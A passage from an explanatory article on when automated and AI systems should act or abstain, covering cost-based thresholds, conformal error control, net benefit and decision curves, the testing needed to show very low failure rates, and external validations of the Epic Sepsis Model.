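A company whose errors are costly should therefore not rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 99% sure". It can instead have a separate program compare a calibrated probability with the threshold. Moon tried this, and at a threshold of 50% the program beat the "I abstain" instruction. But at a threshold of 75%, the program did worse than the instruction when Moon had calibrated the probabilities on a different set of questions.

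Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, attempted it anyway. They gave each of 15,000 questions its own error cost *L* by having AI judges pick, from groups of four questions, those where a failure would do the most and the least harm. People checked a selection. A correct answer earns 1, and refusing a question that has an answer costs $C_R$, because the user must then look elsewhere. The model should answer when

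$$p \ge \frac{L - C_R}{1+L}$$

If the penalty is 9 for an error and zero for a refusal, the accuracy threshold for acting is 90%. If the penalty for a refusal is 2, as in the main tests, the threshold falls to 70%.

Lei and colleagues compared 20 models. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered the largest share of answerable questions, about 75%, but its overall utility score was 0.73, while Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and scored 0.82. This shows that a more accurate model can be less useful, but it is weaker evidence about how models weigh costs, because much of Gemini's lead came from a general readiness to refuse. Half the questions were ones that a model should refuse, and Gemini correctly refused 92% of those, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

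### Limiting errors among accepted answers

Chow's rule takes the probabilities as given, so it can't guarantee how many of the accepted answers will be right. Newer methods set the cut-off from observed errors instead, and aim to keep the share of accepted answers that are wrong below a chosen limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents such a method for a model that an organisation runs on its own premises and keeps retraining. Its running example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check.

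In the main tests, the model answers each question five times, and its confidence score is the share of answers that agree with the majority. The method tests 15 possible cut-offs for this score. For each one, it keeps a running balance of imaginary bets that answers scoring above the cut-off fail less often than the limit allows. The balance grows when such an answer passes the check and shrinks when one fails. If the cut-off is unsafe, the chance that the balance ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%, however long the hospital keeps monitoring, so reaching that level is good evidence that the cut-off is safe. The method uses the lowest cut-off whose balance has reached that level and withholds every answer if none has.

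Khosravi and Huo ran the method on 480 simulated streams of questions from eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical problems, and the error rate never exceeded the limit. In their main comparison, which used limits from 5% to 25%, the method released about 53% of answers on average. On one set of medical exam questions, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time. With a limit of 20%, the method released 39% of the model's answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. The error rate also stayed within the limit in 100 runs with models that were being retrained.

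The hardest test put the questions in deliberately awkward orders. There were again no violations across its 160 streams, but in 9 of the 16 set-ups the method released nothing. This failure is safe, but it leaves the hospital without a system. The guarantee also covers only errors that the automatic check can detect. If the check covers only doses, contraindications and guideline citations, a wrong diagnosis followed by a correct dose counts as a success.

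A limit on the average error rate also does not limit the risk in each case. If 5% of released answers are wrong on average, some may have had a 40% chance of being wrong. The limit counts every error equally, whether it is a misspelt drug name or a fatal dose. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) offers a method that can weight errors by the size of the loss, provided that new cases resemble those used to set it up and the possible loss has an upper bound.

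### Net benefit and decision curves

Thresholds can also help people choose between systems. Net benefit is a score that counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by their relative harm:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases and $p_t$ is the threshold probability. The weight $p_t/(1-p_t)$ equals the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. At a threshold of 5% the weight is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out the benefit of catching one infection.

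*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) illustrates this with an invented study of 100 men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. Doctors normally take a tissue sample, or biopsy, from all such men. With a new marker, they would biopsy only 72 of them and find 22 of the cancers. If a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, the threshold is 10% and the weight is 1/9. Biopsy for everyone then has a net benefit of 25% − 75%/9, or 16.7%, and using the marker has a net benefit of 22% − 50%/9, or 16.4%. At this threshold, sparing 25 men a needless biopsy doesn't make up for missing three cancers.

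The model with the higher AUC, a measure of how well a system ranks cases, can be the wrong choice. In an invented example, two models each sort 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, into a high-risk and a low-risk group. The high-risk group contains 60 ill and 10 healthy patients under model A, and 95 ill and 400 healthy patients under model B. Both models are perfectly calibrated, because the risk they assign to each patient is the true rate of illness in that patient's group. For the high-risk and low-risk groups, those rates are 86% and 4.3% under A, and 19% and 1% under B. Model A has the higher AUC, 0.79 against 0.75. The table gives the net benefit of each strategy per 1,000 patients.

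| Threshold probability | Model A | Model B | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81.6 | 86.8 | 81.6 | 0 |
| 5% | 59.5 | 73.9 | 52.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 58.9 | 50.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 57.5 | 0 | −125 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, Model B is better despite its lower AUC. It finds 35 more ill patients than Model A but raises 390 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra patient found. A 5% threshold implies that up to 19 would be acceptable. Above a threshold of about 8%, Model A is better. The AUC can't reflect this because it doesn't include how harmful each kind of error is.

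A decision curve graphs such a table, with threshold probability on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. The reader first decides which thresholds are reasonable for the decision and ignores the rest of the graph. Within that range, the highest line marks the best strategy. The lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one matter as much as the models' lines, because a model that doesn't beat both is not worth using. In the table, Model A at 2% does no better than flagging everyone because it flags everyone at that threshold.

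The height of a line on a decision curve plot shows net benefit, measured in true positives. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg explain that a net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding seven cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. They also argue for choosing the option with the highest net benefit even if its lead is not statistically significant, since a doctor has to choose something. This makes sense for a choice between two similar tests, but it is less convincing as a reason to replace a safe routine with a new system after a small study, because a hospital can usually wait for more data.

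### Wrong probabilities

All of these rules depend on probabilities that match how often the system is right. Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, and an error loses 99 times what a correct action gains. At 99% accuracy it would break even, but at 95% it loses, on average, four times the gain from a correct action each time it acts. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

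A system's probabilities don't have to be exact, but they do have to fall on the right side of the threshold for acting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Net benefit also reflects bad calibration without a separate test, because it counts real outcomes among the cases that the model would flag. In the prostate example, a slightly miscalibrated model did worse than biopsying everyone at very low thresholds.

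Probabilities that are accurate for one group of patients may be wrong for another. Elkan gives a correction for the case where only the base rate changes. Suppose an alarm developed on wards where 2% of patients have an infection moves to a ward where 20% do. When it gives a patient a 5% chance of infection, the corrected figure is about 39%. The correction works only if infected patients look the same on both wards, and uninfected patients do too. High thresholds are hard to check even without such a change, since at 99.9% a developer is looking for one error in 1,000 cases that meet the threshold.

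### Disputed costs

People who know a decision well can still disagree about how bad each possible error would be. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, showed 200 clinicians descriptions of patients with randomly varied probabilities of disease and asked what they would do. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, American doctors moved from testing to treatment at a probability of 76% and Swiss doctors at 58%. For influenza, American doctors began testing at 4.5% and Swiss doctors at 32%. Differences between the two health systems may explain part of this, but a system built with one country's thresholds would act at the wrong probabilities in the other.

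The threshold for treatment also varies between patients. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that prevents one in ten heart attacks and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how bad the patient considers the harm of treatment. Someone who fears the side effect twice as much as a heart attack would have a threshold of 20%.

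The usual reply is that a decision curve covers a range of thresholds, so nobody needs to agree on just one. Vickers and colleagues show how a urologist might justify a range of 5% to 20% for prostate biopsies. Biopsies cause infection in about 4% of men, so a cancer risk below 5% hardly justifies one, and few patients would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. If one model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, disagreement about the threshold doesn't affect which model to choose. Vickers and colleagues also argue that if nobody can name even a rough threshold, nobody can use the model's probabilities to make decisions.

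This works well when the curves don't cross within the range. The curves for models A and B cross at about 8%, so a hospital choosing between them for patients whose reasonable thresholds run from 5% to 20% would have to settle the question of values or use different models for different patients. The range can also be too wide to help. If estimates of the damage from a wrong database deletion run from 99 to 99,999 times the gain, the threshold lies between 99% and 99.999%, and the evidence needed at the two ends is very different.

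A single cost ratio can also hide who bears the harm. Elkan's card example counts only the bank's money, so refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 whether the customer tries another card or is stranded abroad without a hotel. Net benefit has a similar weakness because it adds up all patients. If the five patients whom Model B misses all belong to one small minority, its net benefit is the same as if they were spread across the hospital. Separate decision curves for each group would show the difference. It also matters who sets the range. Vickers and colleagues think patients need not take part directly, since a researcher can allow for their varying preferences. That may be fair for prostate biopsies, which urologists discuss with patients every day, but it is harder to accept when the researcher works for the company selling the system.

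### Ruinous losses

Using expected value means giving a large, rare loss the same weight as many small ones with the same total. This is reasonable if the same party can absorb the loss and carry on. Suppose an AI agent earns a firm $1 for each correct action, costs it $999 for each wrong one, and is right 99.95% of the time. Its accuracy is above the break-even threshold of 99.9%, and it earns an average of 50 cents per action. But if the firm has no reserves, there is a 39% chance that an error will bankrupt it before it has earned enough to pay for one. The average profit includes the gains of firms that avoided an early error, and those gains don't cover the losses of a firm that went bankrupt.

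Defenders of expected value can reply that the firm used the wrong value for *L*. If bankruptcy is worse than a loss of $999, *L* should be higher, which raises the certainty required. This is correct in principle, but the threshold then depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure well, and as *L* grows without limit the required probability approaches 100%. Safaei and Assadi (2020), in *Regularization and False Alarms Quantification*, conclude that people should not rely on a model alone where the cost of an error is intolerable or impossible to quantify, as with faults in aircraft engines. Risk measures designed for extreme losses also need data about events that have rarely or never happened.

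Limiting a loss is often easier than estimating it. A bank can cap the size of the payments an agent may approve, and a company can require a person to approve any deletion that its backups don't cover. If the firm in the example could pay 20 cents per action for insurance that capped its loss from any error at $99, a correct action would earn 80 cents. The threshold would fall from 99.9% to about 99.2%, and the firm could recover from an error if it held a modest reserve.

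## How much testing a low failure rate requires

A company that knows how accurate its system must be still has to show that it is. If a wrong deletion does 999 times as much harm as a correct one does good, an AI agent may get at most one deletion in 1,000 wrong. The obvious way to check is to run the agent many times and count the errors. This gives a failure rate, meaning failures per use, per hour or per mile under stated conditions. Lower failure rates take more runs to demonstrate, and for the most dangerous uses the number of runs quickly becomes impractical.

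### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as *p* grows. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

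The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *n* trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The agent would therefore need about 3,000 correct deletions in a row. Limiting the possible loss shortens the test. In the earlier example, insurance lowered the required accuracy from 99.9% to about 99.2%, which cut the number of error-free actions needed to about 375.

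A test that allows some failures has to be longer. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives multipliers of 3 for no failures, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 10.5 for five.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | With one | With two | With five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 | 1,050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 10,500 |
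| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 105,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 1.05 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 10.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 10.5 billion |

The shortest test, which allows no failures, is the most likely to reject a good system. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than a target of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. It would almost certainly pass the longer test that allows five failures. The tester has to choose between these tests in advance, because someone who keeps extending a test until the failure count is low enough to pass will accept too many bad systems.

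Only cases where the failure could occur count as trials. To show that an infection alarm misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 infections, a hospital needs to test it on 3,000 infected patients without a miss. If 2% of patients are infected, the hospital would have to monitor about 150,000 patients to find that many.

### A million years of testing

Civil airliners have a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

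*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to measure the reliability of a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. The expected wait for one failure is about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target would take three times as long, without any failures. Butler and Finelli note that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten units.

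### Fixing bugs and adding backups

Engineers normally fix each bug they find, so the failure rate falls during testing. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to this decline for each of six programs and extended it down to the target. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth, and the fitted line implied that each further fix would cut the rate about fourfold. At ten inputs a second, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the trend continues at rates far too low for anyone to check.

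Finding and fixing bugs improves reliability less and less as testing continues, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug that is worse than the old one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) therefore recommends treating a repaired safety-critical program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the last fix.

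Another approach is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the output that the majority of versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail on only about three inputs in a trillion. Fairly short tests of each version would then support a very strong claim about the reliability of the whole system.

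Different versions of a program do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than independent versions would.

Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version of a program has a separate 10% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs. They actually fail together once in 10,000, because both fail on 1% of the hard inputs. Extra versions usually help, but measuring how much requires testing the combined system, which takes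 as long as testing a single version for the same failure rate. Using one AI model to check another raises the same problem if both tend to fail on the same cases.

Littlewood suggests a more promising design, in which a very simple system backs up a complex one. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has a main protection system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler backup made of fixed wiring. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no design flaw. Even if a flawed backup always failed when the main system did, the chance that both fail on a given demand would be only one in a million. This assumes that the chance of a flaw in the backup is unrelated to failures of the main system, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. A short fixed program that blocks an AI agent's large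 payments could serve as a similar backup, though it would not stop harmful small payments.

### Systems that can be tested quickly

Butler and Finelli make one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. Testing can then cover centuries of use in a short time. The table shows how long it would take, on average, to see one failure at their target rate if each test takes a tenth of a second.

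| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They consider these figures optimistic, because slower systems usually need longer for each input and someone must also determine whether each answer is right.

A reactor's protection system fits the exception well because it acts only when something goes wrong. Littlewood reports that the evidence on Sizewell B's main protection system did not at first support the intended limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, so experts accepted a claim of one in 1,000 instead. Supporting the original figure at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers later tested the system on that scale.

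Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is practical more often than people assume. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, built a test system that ran and checked 320 cases a second on each processor core. Showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than one in a million takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, which one core could complete at that speed in about four hours.

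Ashmore also points out that some programs have few enough possible inputs that testers can try them all. A program that takes three numbers from 0 to 255 and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million possible inputs, which 32 cores could test in under four hours. Exhaustive testing is impractical for a language model because, at the same speed, testing every prompt of just ten ordinary keyboard characters would take about 185 million years.

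Ashmore argues that even a rough estimate of how often software fails can be useful, because engineers who assume that it almost never fails may spend money improving the wrong part of a machine. But Ashmore accepts that some software can't feasibly be tested enough. A program that runs continuously would need 4.61 million hours of testing to support a rate of one failure in a million hours.

For many AI systems, judging the answers is a bigger obstacle than running the tests. An infection alarm can process stored records in seconds, but doctors must establish which patients were infected, and a hospital has a limited number of records. If an expert needs ten minutes to check a piece of legal advice, 3,000 answers take 500 hours and three million take about 280 years of full-time work. An agent that deletes duplicate records is easier to test on a large scale. Its developers can plant known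 duplicates in a copy of the database and have a simple program check every deletion, although planted duplicates may be easier to spot than real ones.

If a check is cheap and dependable, a company can often run it on every output in real use as well as in testing. The AI's failure rate then matters less than how often the check misses a bad output.

### Safety levels and driverless cars

The international standard IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems defines four safety integrity levels, with stricter limits on failure where more risk reduction is needed. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the failure-free hours that would support each level for a system in continuous use. The last column converts the 95% figure into years for a single unit.

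| Level | Failure rate below | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 99% confidence | Years for one unit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

Systems that act only on demand are easier to test. Reaching 95% confidence takes 30 failure-free demands at level 1, rising to 30,000 at level 4.

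Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive the following distance without a death:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0000000109)} \approx \frac{3.00}{0.0000000109} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

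A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

This best case assumes no fatal crashes, but even a very safe fleet will eventually have one. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars that are 20% safer than human drivers would have to be driven for the test to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer by any amount.

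| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any, to match humans | Miles to prove an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column is so much larger because a 20% difference is hard to distinguish from chance variation. If the death rate were only 5% lower, proving the difference would take 215 billion miles. Crashes and injuries are much more practical to measure, but a fleet with fewer minor crashes does not necessarily have fewer deadly ones.

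Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 autonomous cars would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to measure the death rate to within 20%. The software researcher Derek Jones objected to the assumption of 100 cars in a mailing-list exchange with Lorenzo Strigini, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025). He replied that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and his point matters more as commercial fleets grow. But a large fleet exposes the public to the risk before it has supplied the evidence, and Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before anyone allows that many cars onto the roads.

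### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test results, but engineers usually also know something about how a system works and how its developers built it. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test. The test results then update those probabilities.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider someone who knows nothing beforehand and treats all failure rates as equally likely. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, that person's probability that the system will run for another *t* hours without one is

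$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. An observer could conclude from the same test that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours only by having believed almost the same thing beforehand. In one example, the starting probability is 46%, so the test adds very little.

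A good track record isn't enough evidence either. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success, which leaves far too much doubt for an aircraft's controls. Littlewood notes that engineers have often judged safety well without statistical proof, as the record of recent airliners shows, but they have also been badly wrong, as with the Ariane 5 rocket.

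A full prior is also difficult to specify, because it must assign a probability to every possible failure rate and few people have such detailed beliefs. When a test produces few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

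For a test without failures, the worst case is easy to work out. Suppose an assessor has confidence *θ* that a car meets an ambitious goal *ε*, and wants to know whether its death rate is below a less demanding limit *p*. The most pessimistic prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and all the rest just above *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below *p* is at least

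$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Let *p* be the human death rate and *ε* a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the car meets the goal needs about 273 million miles to reach 95% confidence that it is safer than a human driver. One who starts at 90% needs about 69 million, and one who starts at 10% needs about 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million can therefore be too high or too low, depending on what people have good reason to believe beforehand. (Their 95% also has a different meaning. It describes how rarely a car as deadly as a human driver would pass the test, not the probability that this car is safer.)

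The method makes the assessor's uncertainty explicit, but it doesn't test whether the starting confidence is justified. Someone who starts at 95% needs no test miles at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on simulations, the record of similar systems and checks of simpler safety equipment, such as a device that brings the car to a stop. This is reasonable, but a company selling the car benefits from a high figure, so the evidence for it needs as much scrutiny as the road test.

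### When the numbers apply

The calculations assume that test cases come from the same mix as cases in real use. Suppose a system always fails on a certain kind of input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test cases but 1 in 100 real ones. It has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The tester would put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when in real use it is 1 in 100.

Differences between test conditions and operating conditions are easy to miss. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a program whose developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of clean records from places with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence.

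Ladkin doubts that even 100 million failure-free hours could establish the reliability of an operating system, because the exact sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown will never recur. This seems too strict, since the tested sequences only have to come from the same population as future ones, not match them exactly. But showing that they come from the same population is very hard in practice when the inputs are so complicated.

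Testers also have to notice every failure. If they notice only half, the upper bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*, and if they always miss one kind of failure, the test can't show how common it is. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the answers now matter more as a result. The same doubts apply when one AI model grades another's answers.

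The trials must also be independent. If an AI agent carries its memory from one task to the next, an early mistake can affect hundreds of later tasks, and 3,000 tasks may provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. Starting each task from the same clean state avoids this problem, provided the agent also works that way in real use.

Finally, the system has to stay the same, and many AI systems change often. Suppose a company handles 100,000 cases a month and replaces its model every month. Even if no case ever goes wrong, the current model's record can support a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 33,000. To add the records of earlier models, the company needs some reason to believe that the updates did not make failures more likely. Zhao and colleagues consider one possible reason for cars, that a separate safety system stays the same and catches most of the driving software's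 mistakes. They treat this only as a first approximation, because an update can change which mistakes the safety system has to catch. They also extend their method so that assessors can state how they expect an update to change the failure rate.

Strigini accepts that these conditions rarely hold exactly, but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. For example, 50,000 error-free tests alone can't support a developer's claim of fewer than one serious error per million uses, however realistic the tests were. Even under perfect conditions, they rule out only error rates above about 1 in 17,000.

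## Diagnostic accuracy studies and the case of sepsis alerts

To find out how often an infection alarm is right, a hospital has to run it on real patients and establish by other means which of them were infected. The standard method for this is the diagnostic accuracy study, which researchers developed for blood tests and scans and now apply to AI. They have repeatedly tested the Epic Sepsis Model this way. Hundreds of American hospitals use this program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.

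### How an accuracy study works

Researchers first define a population, such as every adult admitted to a hospital between January and June. They run the test on all these patients and compare the results with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. They then tabulate the true and false positives and negatives and use them to calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value.

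Researchers should fix the threshold for a positive result before they see the data, because a threshold picked afterwards will partly fit chance patterns in that sample. The people who apply the reference standard should not know the test result, since a positive result may make them look harder for disease.

The share of sick patients in a study also has to match the share in practice. If researchers tested the infection alarm from the earlier example, with its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on 500 infected patients and 500 healthy ones, its positive predictive value would be 89%. On wards where 2% of patients are infected, it would be 14%.

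Recruiting sick and healthy people separately can also distort sensitivity and specificity. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the sick patients in such studies tend to be very sick and the healthy ones very healthy, which makes both groups easy to classify. Leaving out difficult cases has a similar effect. In a study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn, emergency doctors using ultrasound found 70% of blood clots in the leg, while studies with less strict enrolment reported 100%.

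### Checking only some patients, and treating them

Another bias arises when researchers check mainly the patients the test flagged. Suppose the hospital takes blood cultures from all 1,140 patients flagged by its infection alarm, but from only a tenth of the 8,860 others. The cultures would confirm the 160 true positives and reveal about 4 of the 40 missed infections. Among patients with a culture, sensitivity would appear to be 98% instead of 80%, and specificity 47% instead of 90%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this partial verification bias. If the researchers instead assumed that everyone without a culture was healthy, they would get the same inflated sensitivity, but specificity would still appear to be about 90%, leaving no sign of the problem.

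Sometimes the reference standard includes the test itself. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeon's decision to operate, which surgeons made after looking at the scans.

Treatment can also change the recorded outcome. If doctors give antibiotics early and the patient recovers before any organ is affected, the record will show no sepsis, and a correct warning will count as a false alarm. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency. A model trained on such records may underestimate the risk that patients who respond well to treatment would face without it. Developers can address this by training the model only on untreated patients, but this works only if the records capture why doctors treated the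 others.

Reviewers can check for such problems with QUADAS-3, a checklist released in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using it describe the ideal accuracy study for their question and then judge each estimate separately, whereas with the previous version they judged each study as a whole. This suits sepsis alerts well because a single study can produce very different estimates from the same data.

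### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records in the United States, released a model in 2018 that uses a patient's record to calculate a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

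Hundreds of hospitals were already using the sepsis model in 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by outsiders on patients whose data had not been used to develop the model. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays they examined. The model flagged 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, which gave it a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Its AUC was 0.63.

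In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the shortfall in accuracy on the labels used to develop the model. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by starting treatment.

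A 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues, reported in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), measured how much the timing of the model's scores affected its accuracy. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted all of the scores and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered any test or treatment suggesting they suspected sepsis.

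Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each health system has to set its own. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model, which caught only a third of the cases, would then have caught even fewer. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, since an early warning might have saved some of them. But to find them, staff would have had to look into 6,971 flagged stays, or about 38 for each patient.

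The timing of alerts was also poor. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. They calculated the accuracy of the same alerts over two periods:

| Sepsis counted if it occurred | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Within 6 hours after the alert | 14.7% | 7.6% |
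| At any time during the hospital stay | 41.5% | 31.4% |

The second row looks much better because it includes 1,703 more patients who had both an alert and sepsis. But in about half of all patients who had both, the alert came after sepsis had begun, so many of the alerts counted as correct in the 31.4% came too late to serve as warnings.

Results also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of version 1 and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. A hospital has to test such a model on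 its own wards to know how well it works there, which researchers call local validation.

### Version 2 at four health systems

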